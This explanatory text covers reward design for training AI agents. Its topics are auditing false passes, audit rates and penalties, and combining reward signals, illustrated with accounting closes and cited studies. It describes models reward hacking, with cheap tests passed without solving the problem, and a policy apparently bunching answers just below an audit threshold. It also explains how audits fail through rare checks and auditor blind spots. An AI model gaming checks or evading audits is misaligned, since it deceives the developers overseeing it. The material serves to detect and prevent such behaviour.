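A developer who can't audit half of everything may still be able to audit all the passes in the groups that matter most. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a rule of this kind in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. At each training step, the program sorts the groups by how many of their attempts passed the cheap check. It then audits every pass in each group, starting with the group that has the fewest, until the budget runs out.

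Here is how the rule would work for five month-end closes, each with eight attempts, and a budget of six audits. The rewards are those of the illustration, with plain subtraction of the mean:

| Close | Attempts that passed | Advantage of a false pass if nobody audits it | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +2.63 | 1 |
| B | 2 | +2.25 | 2 |
| C | 3 | +1.88 | 3 |
| D | 6 | +0.75 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 0 | 0 |

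A false pass receives the largest advantage when few other attempts pass, so an audit in close A prevents more harm than one in close D. In close E every advantage is zero, whether or not the passes are genuine. A low pass count may also mean that the task is hard and the passes are suspect. In the first five steps of one experiment, 55% to 63% of audits under this rule found a false pass, compared with 44% to 46% when the program chose groups at random.

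Li and colleagues proved that the rule minimizes the total advantage going to false passes among rules that audit whole groups, depend only on pass counts and use one fixed penalty. The proof assumes that the value of an audit never rises with the number of passes. The rule was the best of this class in 123 of 144 tests on recorded attempts and came very close in the rest.

Their penalty is also designed around the group comparison. If a pass earns *a* and an ordinary failure earns *b*, an attempt that fails its audit receives 2*b* − *a*. With rewards of 3.5 and 0.5, that is 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5. Li and colleagues call this the *reflected penalty*, because it puts the attempt as far below an honest failure as a false pass would have been above it. In a group with one false pass and three honest failures, the effect on plain advantages is:

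- no audit: +2.25 for the false pass and −0.75 for each failure;
- audit with a reward of 0.5: zero for all four;
- audit with a reward of −2.5: −2.25 for the false pass and +0.75 for each failure.

The middle line merely stops the group from teaching a bad habit. The last one teaches the policy to avoid it.

### What happened in training

The researchers trained small models on two kinds of task: programming problems from the site LeetCode, and Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles that the model solves by writing code. In both, the model had already learned ways to satisfy a cheap test without solving the problem, and about a quarter of its attempts were false passes. Training then continued for 40 steps with a stricter test as the auditor. On LeetCode, the budget was a third of the passes at each step and the penalty reward was −2.5:

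| Selection on LeetCode | False passes in the last ten steps | Audits in 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0 |
| Single passes at random | 46–56% | About 2,650 |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | Under 0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

Each range covers three runs, but there was only one run without audits. Targeting used half as many audits because the budget was a share of the passes, and there were fewer passes once the false ones had gone. On problems outside the training set, 49% to 62% of answers were false passes after random group audits, compared with at most 0.3% after targeted ones.

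Targeting the audits did not help without the heavier penalty. When the researchers audited the eight groups with the fewest passes but gave caught attempts a reward of 0.5, false passes ended at 46%, no better than with eight random groups. With a reward of −2.5, they ended at 0.04%. Even when every pass was audited, a reward of 0.5 left between 1% and 21% false passes in three runs. One reason is that some answers used the forbidden trick but were also correct, so they kept their full reward and reinforced the trick. An accounting agent could similarly invent support for a figure that turns out to be correct. The auditor should therefore fail invented support even when the figure is right, as the definition of a successful close requires.

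Auditing also needed a minimum budget to work. Auditing 20% of passes suppressed false passes in both runs, but with 10% audited, false passes still made up 40% and 45% of attempts by the end. At the 10% budget, a harsher penalty (a reward of −11.5) worked for about 15 steps, but false passes then returned and reached 45% when training continued.

On Countdown-Code, targeted group audits again worked where random ones did not, with 0.08% false passes at the end compared with 50%. The researchers used this task for a closer look at an alternative, *inverse-probability weighting*. The idea comes from survey statistics, where a person who had a one-in-four chance of selection stands for four people. In an audit, each caught false pass stands for those that nobody checked, so its penalty grows as audits become rarer:

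reward after a failed audit = *a* + (*c* − *a*) / *p*.

A pass earned a reward of 1.2, the intended reward for a false pass was −0.8, and each case had a 28% chance of being audited. A false pass caught by an audit therefore received 1.2 − 2.0 / 0.28 = −5.94, where 2.0 is the difference between the two rewards. Averaged over audited and unaudited cases, a false pass earned exactly −0.8, as it would have if the program had audited everything.

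Random audits with this weighting cut false passes to below 1%, but the trained models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than those trained with targeted audits. The average reward was correct, but a few very large penalties made each update erratic. Auditing every pass gave accuracy within about two points of the targeted rule, which used 28% as many audits, so the full-audit target did not cause the gap. When the researchers divided by the group's standard deviation, the weighting lost much of its effect, and 19% of attempts were still false passes at the end of training.

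A developer can test an audit plan before committing to a full training run. Li and colleagues used the starting policy's attempts at about 1,000 tasks to calculate whether false passes would have a positive or negative total advantage under the plan. The sign correctly predicted whether training would suppress false passes in 33 of 39 runs. They did not compare this forecast with a simpler one. The forecast requires a trusted verdict on every pass in the trial sample, but that takes far fewer resources than training for 40 steps and then finding that the audit budget was too small.

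The evidence covers models with three or four billion parameters and tasks where the strict test was reliable and easy to run. Each run was short and began when the model was already reward hacking. A professional auditor would be slower and less accurate than that test.

### Frequent mild audits or rare severe ones

With a binary check, an attempt either passes falsely or doesn't. Rubric grades and predicted outcomes are matters of degree, and for these the penalty can grow with the size of the proxy gap. In the audit experiments by Wang and colleagues, an attempt that nobody audited received its proxy score. An audited attempt received

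reward = reference grade − *F* × max(0, proxy gap − τ).

The tolerance τ is a gap that only one answer in ten exceeded before training, and *F* sets the size of the fine. Suppose a memo has a proxy score of 2.0 and a reference grade of 0.5, and the tolerance is 1.0. The gap is 1.5, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.5. The memo receives 0.5 − (5 × 0.5) = −2.0 with *F* = 5, and −24.5 with *F* = 50.

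The researchers varied the audit probability and the fine together so that their product was always 1. Economists use this comparison to ask whether the certainty or the severity of punishment matters more. Judge models then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's on 300 general chat prompts:

| Audits | Share of attempts audited | *F* | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
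| None | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Random, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Random, rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random, intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| Random, frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Every attempt | 100% | – | 75.7% |

Across the three random plans with equal expected fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare, severe audits halved the share of the proxy's gain that was not real, but they barely improved the answers. At a 2% audit probability, a step of 512 attempts contains about ten audits, so a few heavily fined answers can dominate the update. The most negative advantage was −28.7 with rare audits and −7.5 with frequent ones.

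Most of the improvement came from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%. Raising it from 5% to 20% required four times as many audits and gained only half a point, which is less than the variation between repeated runs at 5%. The results strongly support avoiding very rare audits but give little reason to go far beyond 5%. Agents doing long professional tasks may need a different rate from these small chat models.

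Replacing the proxy score with the reference grade in 5% of cases raised the win rate by 1.4 points without a fine and by 4.3 points with one. This agrees with the LeetCode result, in which correcting the score was much less effective than penalizing the attempt.

### Why the two experiments disagree about targeting

In the table above, the targeted plan has the highest win rate of any partial audit, but it also used more audits than planned. A program audited each answer that the main reward model scored much higher than a second reward model did, using a threshold that initially selected 5% of answers. As the policy changed, the two models disagreed more often, and the share of answers audited rose to 8.2%. Per thousand audits, targeted and random selection improved the win rate by almost the same amount, but on LeetCode random selection failed altogether.

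The penalties explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues raised the penalty when they made audits rarer. In the main LeetCode comparison, Li and colleagues gave the random plan the same −2.5 penalty as the targeted one and audited a third of passes. By the illustration's arithmetic, random audits needed a probability above one half at that penalty, so their failure is unsurprising. The targeted rule exceeded that threshold in the groups it selected because it audited every pass in them. When Li and colleagues did scale the penalty on Countdown-Code, through inverse-probability weighting, random audits also suppressed the false passes but lost some accuracy.

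The two targeting rules also differ in what they identify. Pass counts show where the training method would reinforce a false pass most strongly. Disagreement between two reward models flags answers that look suspicious, but this helps only if the second model does not share the first one's errors. Neither team tested the other's rule, so the evidence doesn't establish which is better for professional work.

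A policy may also learn to stay just under a fixed audit threshold. Tax economists look for this behavior by counting taxpayers who report incomes just below a point where the rules become stricter. Wang and colleagues made the same count for disagreement scores. Under targeted audits, there were 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than a smooth curve predicted, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. The overall audit rate also rose, so the policy was not escaping audits on a large scale. Still, auditing only entries above a fixed amount would have the same weakness as the simulated tax examiner, since an agent could split an entry to stay below the limit.

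For a close or a contract review, a sensible starting point is to spend most of the audit budget on the groups with the fewest passes and perhaps a quarter on random audits. An agent can't avoid random audits by clearing a threshold, and they reach groups where nearly every attempt passes and a shared bad habit would otherwise go unseen. They can also be used to measure quality, which requires a sample that the selection rule hasn't distorted. These proportions are a guess because neither experiment tried a mixture.

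### What the theory of audits adds

Economists have long studied how an authority should check claims that it can't afford to check in full. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, analyse a model in which people make claims, the authority announces how likely it is to audit each kind of claim, and everyone then claims whatever pays best. A false claim stops paying when

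audit probability > (payment for the false claim − payment for the true one) / penalty.

In their two-group example, the payments are 1 and 2, and a person caught falsely claiming 2 loses 4. The threshold audit rate is (2 − 1) / 4, or 25%. Everybody entitled to 1 claims 2 when the rate is slightly below the threshold, and nobody does when it is slightly above. The authority's own payoff jumps from 0.25 to nearly 1.88 at the threshold, so auditing slightly too little lowers its payoff far more than auditing slightly too often. The formula also gives the 50% in the earlier illustration, where a false pass gains 3 and a caught attempt loses 6.

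The optimal plans don't audit the lowest claim, because nobody gains by making it falsely. For an agent, the equivalent is an attempt that has already failed the checks. But an escalation can be a claim to a high reward. If it earns full credit whenever the records can't settle a matter, the auditor has to check some of the cases the agent escalated for that reason.

A limited budget can also make false claims self-sustaining. Suppose the example has 1,000 people, half of them entitled to the higher payment, and the authority can carry out only 200 audits. If only the 500 entitled people claim it, each claim has a 40% chance of an audit and lying isn't worthwhile. If all 1,000 claim it, the chance falls to 20% and lying becomes worthwhile. The 200 audits can therefore keep people honest if they start out honest, but can't stop the lying once everyone claims the higher payment, which is an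 argument for auditing from the first training step. This may also partly explain why a 10% budget failed on LeetCode, where a quarter of attempts were false passes at the start.

The model is less reliable as a guide to penalties. It implies that an authority can halve its audits if it doubles the penalty, and that larger penalties never do harm. The people in the model know the audit probabilities and work out their best response, but a policy learns only from the rewards it receives. It therefore learns little from a severe penalty that rarely occurs, and the penalty disrupts training when it does occur. The experiments with equal expected fines fit this explanation. Das and colleagues also assume that audits never make mistakes, and leave imperfect audits to later research.

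They do show that the authority may gain nothing by waiting to see the claims before deciding how to audit them. That result applies to a large population in which no single claim matters, when penalties rise no faster than payments. Sorting groups by pass count still helps, because its benefit comes from how the training program computes advantages.

### Who audits, and who checks the auditor

All of this assumes that auditors report what they find. Under an audit system in the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid private firms to measure their pollution. Auditors needed technical degrees, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licences for inaccurate reports. Yet audits often sold for less than it cost to take the measurements.

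Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform over two years with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they changed four things:

- the researchers assigned the auditor at random;
- a central fund paid a flat fee that covered the cost of proper measurement;
- an independent agency repeated 20% of the readings, without warning;
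- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the repeat readings showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the reported figures lay just below it. These false reports were 80% less common under the reform. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from picking better auditors. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

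The experiment introduced all parts of the reform together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Pollution readings also don't involve the kind of judgement needed to set a provision for doubtful debts. But the result is strong evidence that qualifications and rules don't make auditors independent if their income depends on the client's satisfaction.

An AI developer can recreate the same conflict. A contractor who loses work for marking too many of the agent's attempts as failures will mark fewer, and so will an internal team whose bonus depends on a launch date. When the auditor is a model, the danger comes from how the developer trains or selects it. If the developer tries several auditor prompts and keeps the one that agrees most with the training grader, the audits will tend to confirm the grader's mistakes. The developer should instead choose the auditor that agrees most with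 experts on files where the grader was wrong.

If a model performs 15,360 audits, experts can't repeat 20% of them, because that would take 3,072 hours. Repeating 2% would take about 300 hours and be enough to notice if the model's accuracy is slipping. The experts should choose cases at random from both the passes and the failures, and reach a verdict before seeing the model's, because it would be easy to copy.

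Using an auditor from a different model family than the policy probably helps somewhat. Wang and colleagues found that reward models rated answers from their own family about 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high compared with reward models from other families. But training did not widen this advantage, and a reward model's accuracy mattered much more than its family. In professional work, giving the auditor independent access to information probably helps more than choosing a different model family. For example, an auditor can catch an altered bank statement only if it fetches the statement directly instead of relying on the agent's file. In contract review, the auditor should read the supplier's draft and list the serious risks before opening the agent's advice. Otherwise, it may overlook the same clause the agent missed.

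### When the auditor is wrong

An auditor's missed errors reduce the effective audit rate. If the developer audits 60% of false passes but the auditor catches only 80% of those, the chance of a penalty is 48%. In the illustration with a penalty reward of −2.5, that is just below the required half, and a false pass again earns more than an honest failure:

0.52 × 3.5 + 0.48 × (−2.5) = 0.62.

An overall detection rate can hide a kind of fault that the auditor always misses. Suppose the auditor catches every altered document but never notices an accrual calculated from an expired contract. A higher penalty won't discourage the second fault, because it is never penalized. As training drives out the altered documents, the share of false passes that rely on expired contracts will grow, and the auditor's detection rate will fall even though the auditor hasn't changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge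 that an auditor with blind spots would push the policy toward the faults it misses. Experts should therefore check the detection rate for each kind of fault and repeat the test with recent attempts.

False alarms do the opposite harm, and auditing the groups with the fewest passes makes that harm worse. Suppose only one of sixteen attempts gets a hard close right. The rule selects this group first. The good attempt keeps its advantage of +2.81 if the auditor accepts it, but if the auditor wrongly rejects it, the reflected penalty changes the advantage to −2.81 and the update discourages the group's only good work. A second auditor should review a group's only passing attempt before it is penalized. If the two auditors disagree, the developer can leave the group out of the update.

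The penalty should also depend on how sure the auditor can be. A severe penalty carries little risk for the acts that fail an attempt outright, such as a plug entry. On a matter of judgement, such as the size of a provision, the auditor's grade should replace the original one, with no added penalty. Otherwise the agent will learn to avoid any estimate that an auditor might question, perhaps by escalating it.

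### Audits that return after the policy has changed

In the LeetCode and chat experiments, the auditor's verdict arrived before the update that used it. Human audits and some long automatic ones will take too long for that. If a run takes four weeks and an expert needs two days for an audit, the policy will go through about 43 updates before the verdict arrives. That is more updates than each LeetCode run had in total. Without audits, false passes in those runs grew from a quarter of attempts to about half.

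The developer could pause training until the audits return, but a two-day pause at each of 600 steps would add more than three years. Applying the penalty late is possible in principle. The usual correction multiplies the update by

probability of the attempt under the current policy / probability under the policy that made it.

If a habit has become eight times as likely since then, the penalty counts eight times as much, and if the policy has mostly dropped the habit, the penalty counts very little. But the probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of thousands of tokens, so after 43 updates the ratio for a long month-end close will often be either close to zero or enormous. The update then becomes as erratic as one with rare severe fines.

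An expert's late verdict is more useful for improving the cheaper model auditor than for penalizing the attempt the expert reviewed. Suppose the model auditor passes a file on Monday, and on Wednesday an expert finds that the agent supported a March accrual with a contract that had ended in January. The developer can add a check that compares the contract's end date with the accrual period, test it on files with known answers, and apply it to every new attempt within seconds. Although the expert spent two days on one old file, the new check penalizes the same error in the policy's current work.

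The developer should also run the new check on saved attempts from earlier steps to see when the habit began. If the habit has spread widely, restarting from a policy saved before it began may be quicker than training it out. The training program therefore has to keep regular copies of the policy and the complete files from enough attempts to check again.

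## Combining the signals into one reward

A developer may now have several signals for one attempt: the result of the automatic checks, a rubric score, a predicted outcome and perhaps an auditor's verdict. Training requires a single reward, and the rule for combining the signals determines which faults an agent can offset by doing well elsewhere.

Suppose that at a month-end close the ledger and the bank statement differ by $2,640. The explanation is in one of 60 customer emails: a customer paid two invoices together and subtracted an agreed refund. The agent makes four attempts:

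- A finds the email and posts a supported entry.
- B posts a plug entry and writes a confident memo.
- C misses the email, reports the exact difference and what it checked, and asks the controller a specific question.
- D submits a file that the program can't read.

The check tests whether the ledger agrees with the bank, and a grader scores the memo. With equal weights, the results are:

| Attempt | Check | Rubric | Reward | Advantage |
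|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest close | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.34 |
| B, plug entry | 1 | 0.85 | 0.925 | +0.37 |
| C, documented escalation | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| D, malformed file | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.56 |

Training reinforces the plug entry most and discourages the honest question.

### What each rule lets the agent trade away

A weighted sum lets an agent make up for a loss on one signal with a gain on another. With equal weights, an agent that loses 0.1 on the check still raises its total reward if it gains more than 0.1 on the rubric. *What Broke & Why* describes an agent's reward that added points for correctness and for grounding answers in sources, then subtracted penalties for cost and redundancy. This reward improved behaviour more than correctness alone did, but the model earned the grounding points even when its answer was wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found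 that a policy trained on medical tasks could miss the one decision that mattered and make up the lost points with unrequested advice. In one answer, the instruction to call 911 came after 2,165 characters.

A *required condition* sets the reward to zero when the condition fails, so a high score on another signal can't make up for the failure. Multiplying two scores has the same effect when one of them is zero. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) compared adding and multiplying two scores, one from a test of correctness and the other from a second model that compared answers with human demonstrations. Multiplying did much better on arithmetic puzzles solved in code, where cheating was easy to learn and easy for the second model to detect. It made little difference in bug fixing. But an agent gets no credit for good work that fails the condition, so a faulty condition can remove the signal from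 a whole group of attempts.

*Ranked priorities* use a lower signal only to separate attempts that tie on a higher one. With a pass-or-fail check, adding a tenth of the rubric score does this, because a perfect memo that fails the check still scores lower than a poor memo that passes. The agent will then give up any amount of memo quality to pass the check.

Scoring *pass or fail against a reference* gives 1 to an attempt that beats a fixed standard, as Bansal and colleagues did with recorded profits. The agent earns no extra reward for beating the standard by a wider margin. A near miss scores the same as a disaster, so an agent that is behind has an incentive to take risks.

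Here is how each rule scores the four attempts:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Check × rubric | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Check first, then rubric | 1.08 | 1.085 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Pass if the weighted sum reaches 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No rule puts A above B, because neither score depends on whether the document is missing. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) gives a proof that combining complementary reward estimates reduces noise, but combining them can't correct a fault that every estimate misses. The developer has to add a check for supporting documents before the choice of rule can matter.

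### Weights that differ from the written ones

Within a group, only differences between attempts affect the update. If half the attempts pass the check, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the standard deviation of the memos' rubric scores might be 0.03. At equal weights, the check then has about 17 times as much influence as the rubric. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, warns that high-variance components can dominate a summed reward.

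*GDPO* (2026) instead normalizes each component separately within the group before adding them. In a group of two attempts where the second is better on one of two pass-or-fail scores, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second attempt is better on both scores, whereas GDPO doubles them to −1.41 and +1.41. Subtracting the mean alone also distinguishes the two cases. But separate normalization enlarges trivial differences. If four memos score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last gets an advantage of +1.5 for a difference that is probably noise.

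Equally weighted criteria within a rubric can also affect the reward unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the gap between a grader's scores for met and unmet criteria varies by criterion. A grader might score "cites the invoice" at 0.95 when met and 0.05 when unmet, but "uses a reasonable estimate" at 0.6 and 0.4. Meeting the first would then add 4.5 times as much to the reward as meeting the second. Developers should therefore treat the written weights as a first guess and measure how much each signal changes the reward on real attempts.

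Other signals can outweigh a safeguard that has a small weight. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines a rubric and a rule-based check at 9:1, both on a scale up to 25, and describes the rule as an anchor against reward hacking. If the ratio weights the two scores on each attempt, failing the rule lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while one extra point on each of the rubric's five-point scales raises it by 4.5.

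### Why effort moves to what is measured

Economists have long studied this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered whether schools should pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

A small model shows how bad this can get. A contract reviewer on a fixed wage willingly works ten hours and divides them as the client asks. The value of the review is

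hours spent finding risks × hours spent drafting replacements,

because neither is any use without the other. Five hours on each gives 25. The client can count flagged clauses but can't judge drafting, so it adds a bonus for each flag. The reviewer now works 12 hours, all of them on flags, and the review is worth 12 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a result of this kind for a builder whose punctuality is measurable but whose attention to detail isn't. If the unmeasured task is essential and competes for the same attention, the best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

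Usually one task displaces only part of another. When measurement is exact, their formula for the best rate of pay reduces to

rate = value of measured work − value of unmeasured work × amount displaced.

Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 3 and a unit of unmeasured work is worth 4. If each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best reward rate for measured work is 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. If it displaces a whole unit, the best rate is −1, so the employer should discourage the measured work. If the two kinds of work help each other, the best rate is above 3. A developer should therefore give more weight to a check when the easiest way to pass it also improves the rest of the job, as with a check that matches entries to outside records.

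A trainer can't copy the fixed wage, because a policy learns nothing from equal rewards. Prendergast (1999) notes that the theory predicts little explicit performance pay in complex jobs, but reinforcement learning can't do without explicit rewards for performance. Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies carry over. Employers can forbid certain acts instead of adjusting pay to discourage them, which is the economic case for required conditions. They can also split the job, giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure and another the rest. For example, strong automatic rewards could train one agent to reconcile accounts, while rubrics and audits train another to set provisions.

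### Measures that track value but reward the wrong actions

Even measuring everything would not be enough if the measures respond to the wrong actions. Baker (1992) showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that contracts that pay based on a measure other than the employer's real objective generally fail to give ideal incentives, even when the worker is indifferent to risk. How well they work depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

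Suppose half of an accounting firm's clients keep tidy records and half keep messy ones, and the firm counts supported entries:

| Client | Value added by an hour of extra checking | Entries added to the count |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy records | 1 | 3 |
| Messy records | 3 | 1 |

If *h* hours cost *h*²/2, the best plan is one hour for tidy clients and three for messy ones, for an average net value of 2.5. An agent that earns *b* per counted entry will instead spend 3*b* hours on tidy clients and *b* on messy ones, which gives

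average net value = 3*b* − 2.5*b*².

The best rate, *b* = 0.6, yields a gain of only 0.9. At *b* = 1.2 the gain disappears, and higher rates do harm. Yet the count, like the notes beside entries, could correlate closely with quality across the firm's old files, because tidy records raise both. In training, a larger weight or a longer run acts roughly like a larger *b*, so a weakly aligned signal should get a small weight.

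Firms often add a supervisor's judgement to an objective measure. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993, *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*) found that better objective measures can sometimes justify *more* weight on judgement. They argue that better measures can make the relationship more valuable to the firm, which makes it less likely to break its promise of a bonus. A training program gives whatever reward its code specifies, so this argument doesn't help set rubric weights.

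### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask argument to trained models. They assume that work has several qualities, the reward covers only some of them, and the agent divides a limited budget of effort. A quality with true weight *w* and reward weight *r* gets the effective weight

λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*,

where λ is how far the reward drives behaviour. An uncovered quality gets only (1 − λ)*w*. They prove that the agent then puts too little effort into the uncovered qualities, so the total value is below the best possible.

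The proof shows that there is a loss but not that it is large. Consider an example with three equally important qualities, two of them covered at the right weights, where each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With λ = 0.5, the third quality's share of effort falls from 33% to 11%, but total value falls by only 4%. With λ = 0.9, the share falls to 0.5% and total value falls by 14%.

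Some of the assumptions are doubtful for language models:

- **Competing qualities.** Careful reasoning may improve several qualities at once. Wang and Huang accept that this weakens the effect.
- **Good underlying habits.** The part of behaviour that the reward doesn't drive follows the true weights. A policy's earlier training gives no such guarantee.
- **A measurable λ.** They propose comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. A policy trained to write long memos will write them either way, so the comparison would miss the habit.

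They also propose a distortion index, the effective weight divided by the true weight, and interpret a value above 1 as too much effort on a covered quality. This doesn't follow from their model, because the effort budget is fixed and only the ratios between indices affect how it is divided. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the reward overweights one covered quality by a factor of 1.2 and another by a factor of 10. The first has an index of 1.1, but in the square-root example it gets 4% of the effort instead of one third. The index is still useful for comparing qualities with one another.

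Wang and Huang claim that coverage falls towards zero as agents get more tools, because possible interactions grow with the square of the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. But the claim assumes that each interaction needs its own test, whereas checking the final books against bank records can catch errors from many pairs at once. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work. The closest support in professional-style training comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, whose policy met more criteria for including things while its answers became less accurate and less concise.

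In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues reached a related conclusion without assuming a budget. A proxy is unhackable if raising it never lowers the true reward. Across all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. Leaving terms out of the proxy usually doesn't help. For a finite set of policies, unhackable proxies do exist without either reward being constant, so a developer can at least confirm that a reward correctly ranks a list of known good and bad attempts.

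### When one criterion depends on another

A rubric often gives separate points for a fact and for the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose a supplier's draft caps its liability at one year's fees in total, but the agent reads this as one year's fees *per claim* and advises that a data breach could exceed the cap. A weighted sum still gives points for the conclusion, although the client would be relying on a misreading. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses such cases with GEAR, a method that links dependent criteria.

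Before training, a language model reads the task and the rubric and draws links from one criterion to another. Each link has a *retention factor* λ (unrelated to the λ above), the share of the second criterion's credit that survives if the first fails:

- a weak prerequisite keeps 0.6;
- a strong prerequisite keeps 0.2;
- an activation link, for a criterion that applies only in certain circumstances, keeps 0.

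The links are the same for every attempt at the task. If the grader gives the fact a score of *f* and the conclusion a score of *c*, the conclusion earns

*c* × (*f* + (1 − *f*) × λ).

A criterion with several prerequisites has one such factor for each. With *c* = 0.9, the credit for the conclusion is:

| Rule | Fact score 0.1 | Fact score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weak prerequisite | 0.58 | 0.76 |
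| Strong prerequisite | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Hard condition at 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 |

The hard condition jumps from nothing to full credit as the fact score crosses 0.5, so a small grading error can decide everything.

Lv and colleagues trained policies with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks, changing only how they combined the scores. The legal tasks came from PLawBench, a test of legal practice, and asked for case analyses. The rubrics averaged four criteria each. The scores on 50 cases kept out of training were:

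| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard conditions | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (one run) | 71.2 | 68.1 | 78.3 |

The gain of about seven points is consistent. When a model from another family graded the two smaller policies using the benchmark's own instructions, GEAR still led by 74.4 to 68.1. Linking criteria at random did slightly worse than the weighted sum, so the benefit comes from linking the right ones. But the legal training set had only 200 cases, and no lawyer judged whether the answers were correct. People who checked 180 links across the three fields found 92% valid but did not look for missing links.

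GEAR also removes some credit that an answer has earned. In 300 cases labelled by people, it kept 65% of that credit, while hard conditions kept 23%. Losing so much earned credit probably explains why hard conditions did worse than a plain sum. These results don't contradict the success of multiplication in *Right in the Right Way*, where the second model could easily detect cheating. Hard conditions suit facts that a program can establish from the file, but softer links are better for a grader's uncertain verdicts.

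Lv and colleagues also tried a method that takes less work than building a graph, rewriting each dependent criterion to include its prerequisite and then using an ordinary weighted sum. The average score across the three fields and the two smaller policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of the way to GEAR's 73.3. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* left its medical criteria unchanged but grouped them so that they had to be met together, which recovered a third of the lost quality. Shortening the answers recovered almost none. A developer with a small rubric should probably try rewriting or grouping the criteria before building a graph.

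### The full reward for the month-end close

The reward for the close combines these rules in a fixed order:

1. If an auditor has examined the attempt, use the auditor's grade or penalty.
2. Otherwise, give 0 if the file is unreadable or the agent committed an act that fails the attempt outright, such as posting an unsupported entry.
3. Otherwise, give half the check score plus half the rubric score, with dependent criteria linked or rewritten.
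4. Give a documented escalation a check score of 0.6 if the records could have settled the matter, and 1 if they could not.

Attempt C gets 0.6 because it did honest work but missed the email. Its reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70. The mean for the group is now 0.40:

| Attempt | Old reward | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest close | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.5 |
| B, plug entry | 0.925 | 0 | −0.4 |
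| C, documented escalation | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.3 |
| D, malformed file | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

The update now favours the honest close, then the escalation, and discourages the plug entry as strongly as the unreadable file.

The sum in the third step can include a predicted outcome, but only if the prediction is based on records that the agent can't write. Its weight should start small. If the predicted chance of no later correction ranges from 0.94 to 0.98 within a group, a weight of 0.1 changes the reward by at most 0.004 within that group. GDPO normalizes each component separately, which would give the prediction as much influence as the bank check, so a developer who uses GDPO needs to lower the prediction's weight further.

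### Pricing escalation

The score of 0.6 determines how readily the agent asks for help. Suppose its memo earns 0.8 whatever it does, and it has a probability *p* of settling a matter correctly. An honest wrong answer fails the check, so the average rewards are:

- trying: 0.4 + 0.5 × *p*;
- escalating: 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6.

Escalating pays more when *p* is below 0.6. The check score for an escalation is therefore the confidence at which the agent should stop asking, and the client's costs can set it:

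escalation score = 1 − cost of a question / cost of a wrong entry.

If the controller would have to search the emails herself, which costs $240, and a wrong entry costs $600, the score is 0.6. For the earlier $30 question, it would be 0.95.

At a score of 1, escalating is never worse than trying. Take a group in which two attempts settle the matter, one gets it wrong and one escalates:

| Escalation score | Rewards | Average advantage of trying | Advantage of escalating |
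|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.40, 0.90 | −0.04 | +0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.40, 0.70 | +0.01 | −0.03 |

With full credit, each such update moves the agent towards escalating, even though the agent gets two out of three matters right. Once all four attempts escalate, they all earn 0.90, so no difference in reward within the group pushes the agent back.

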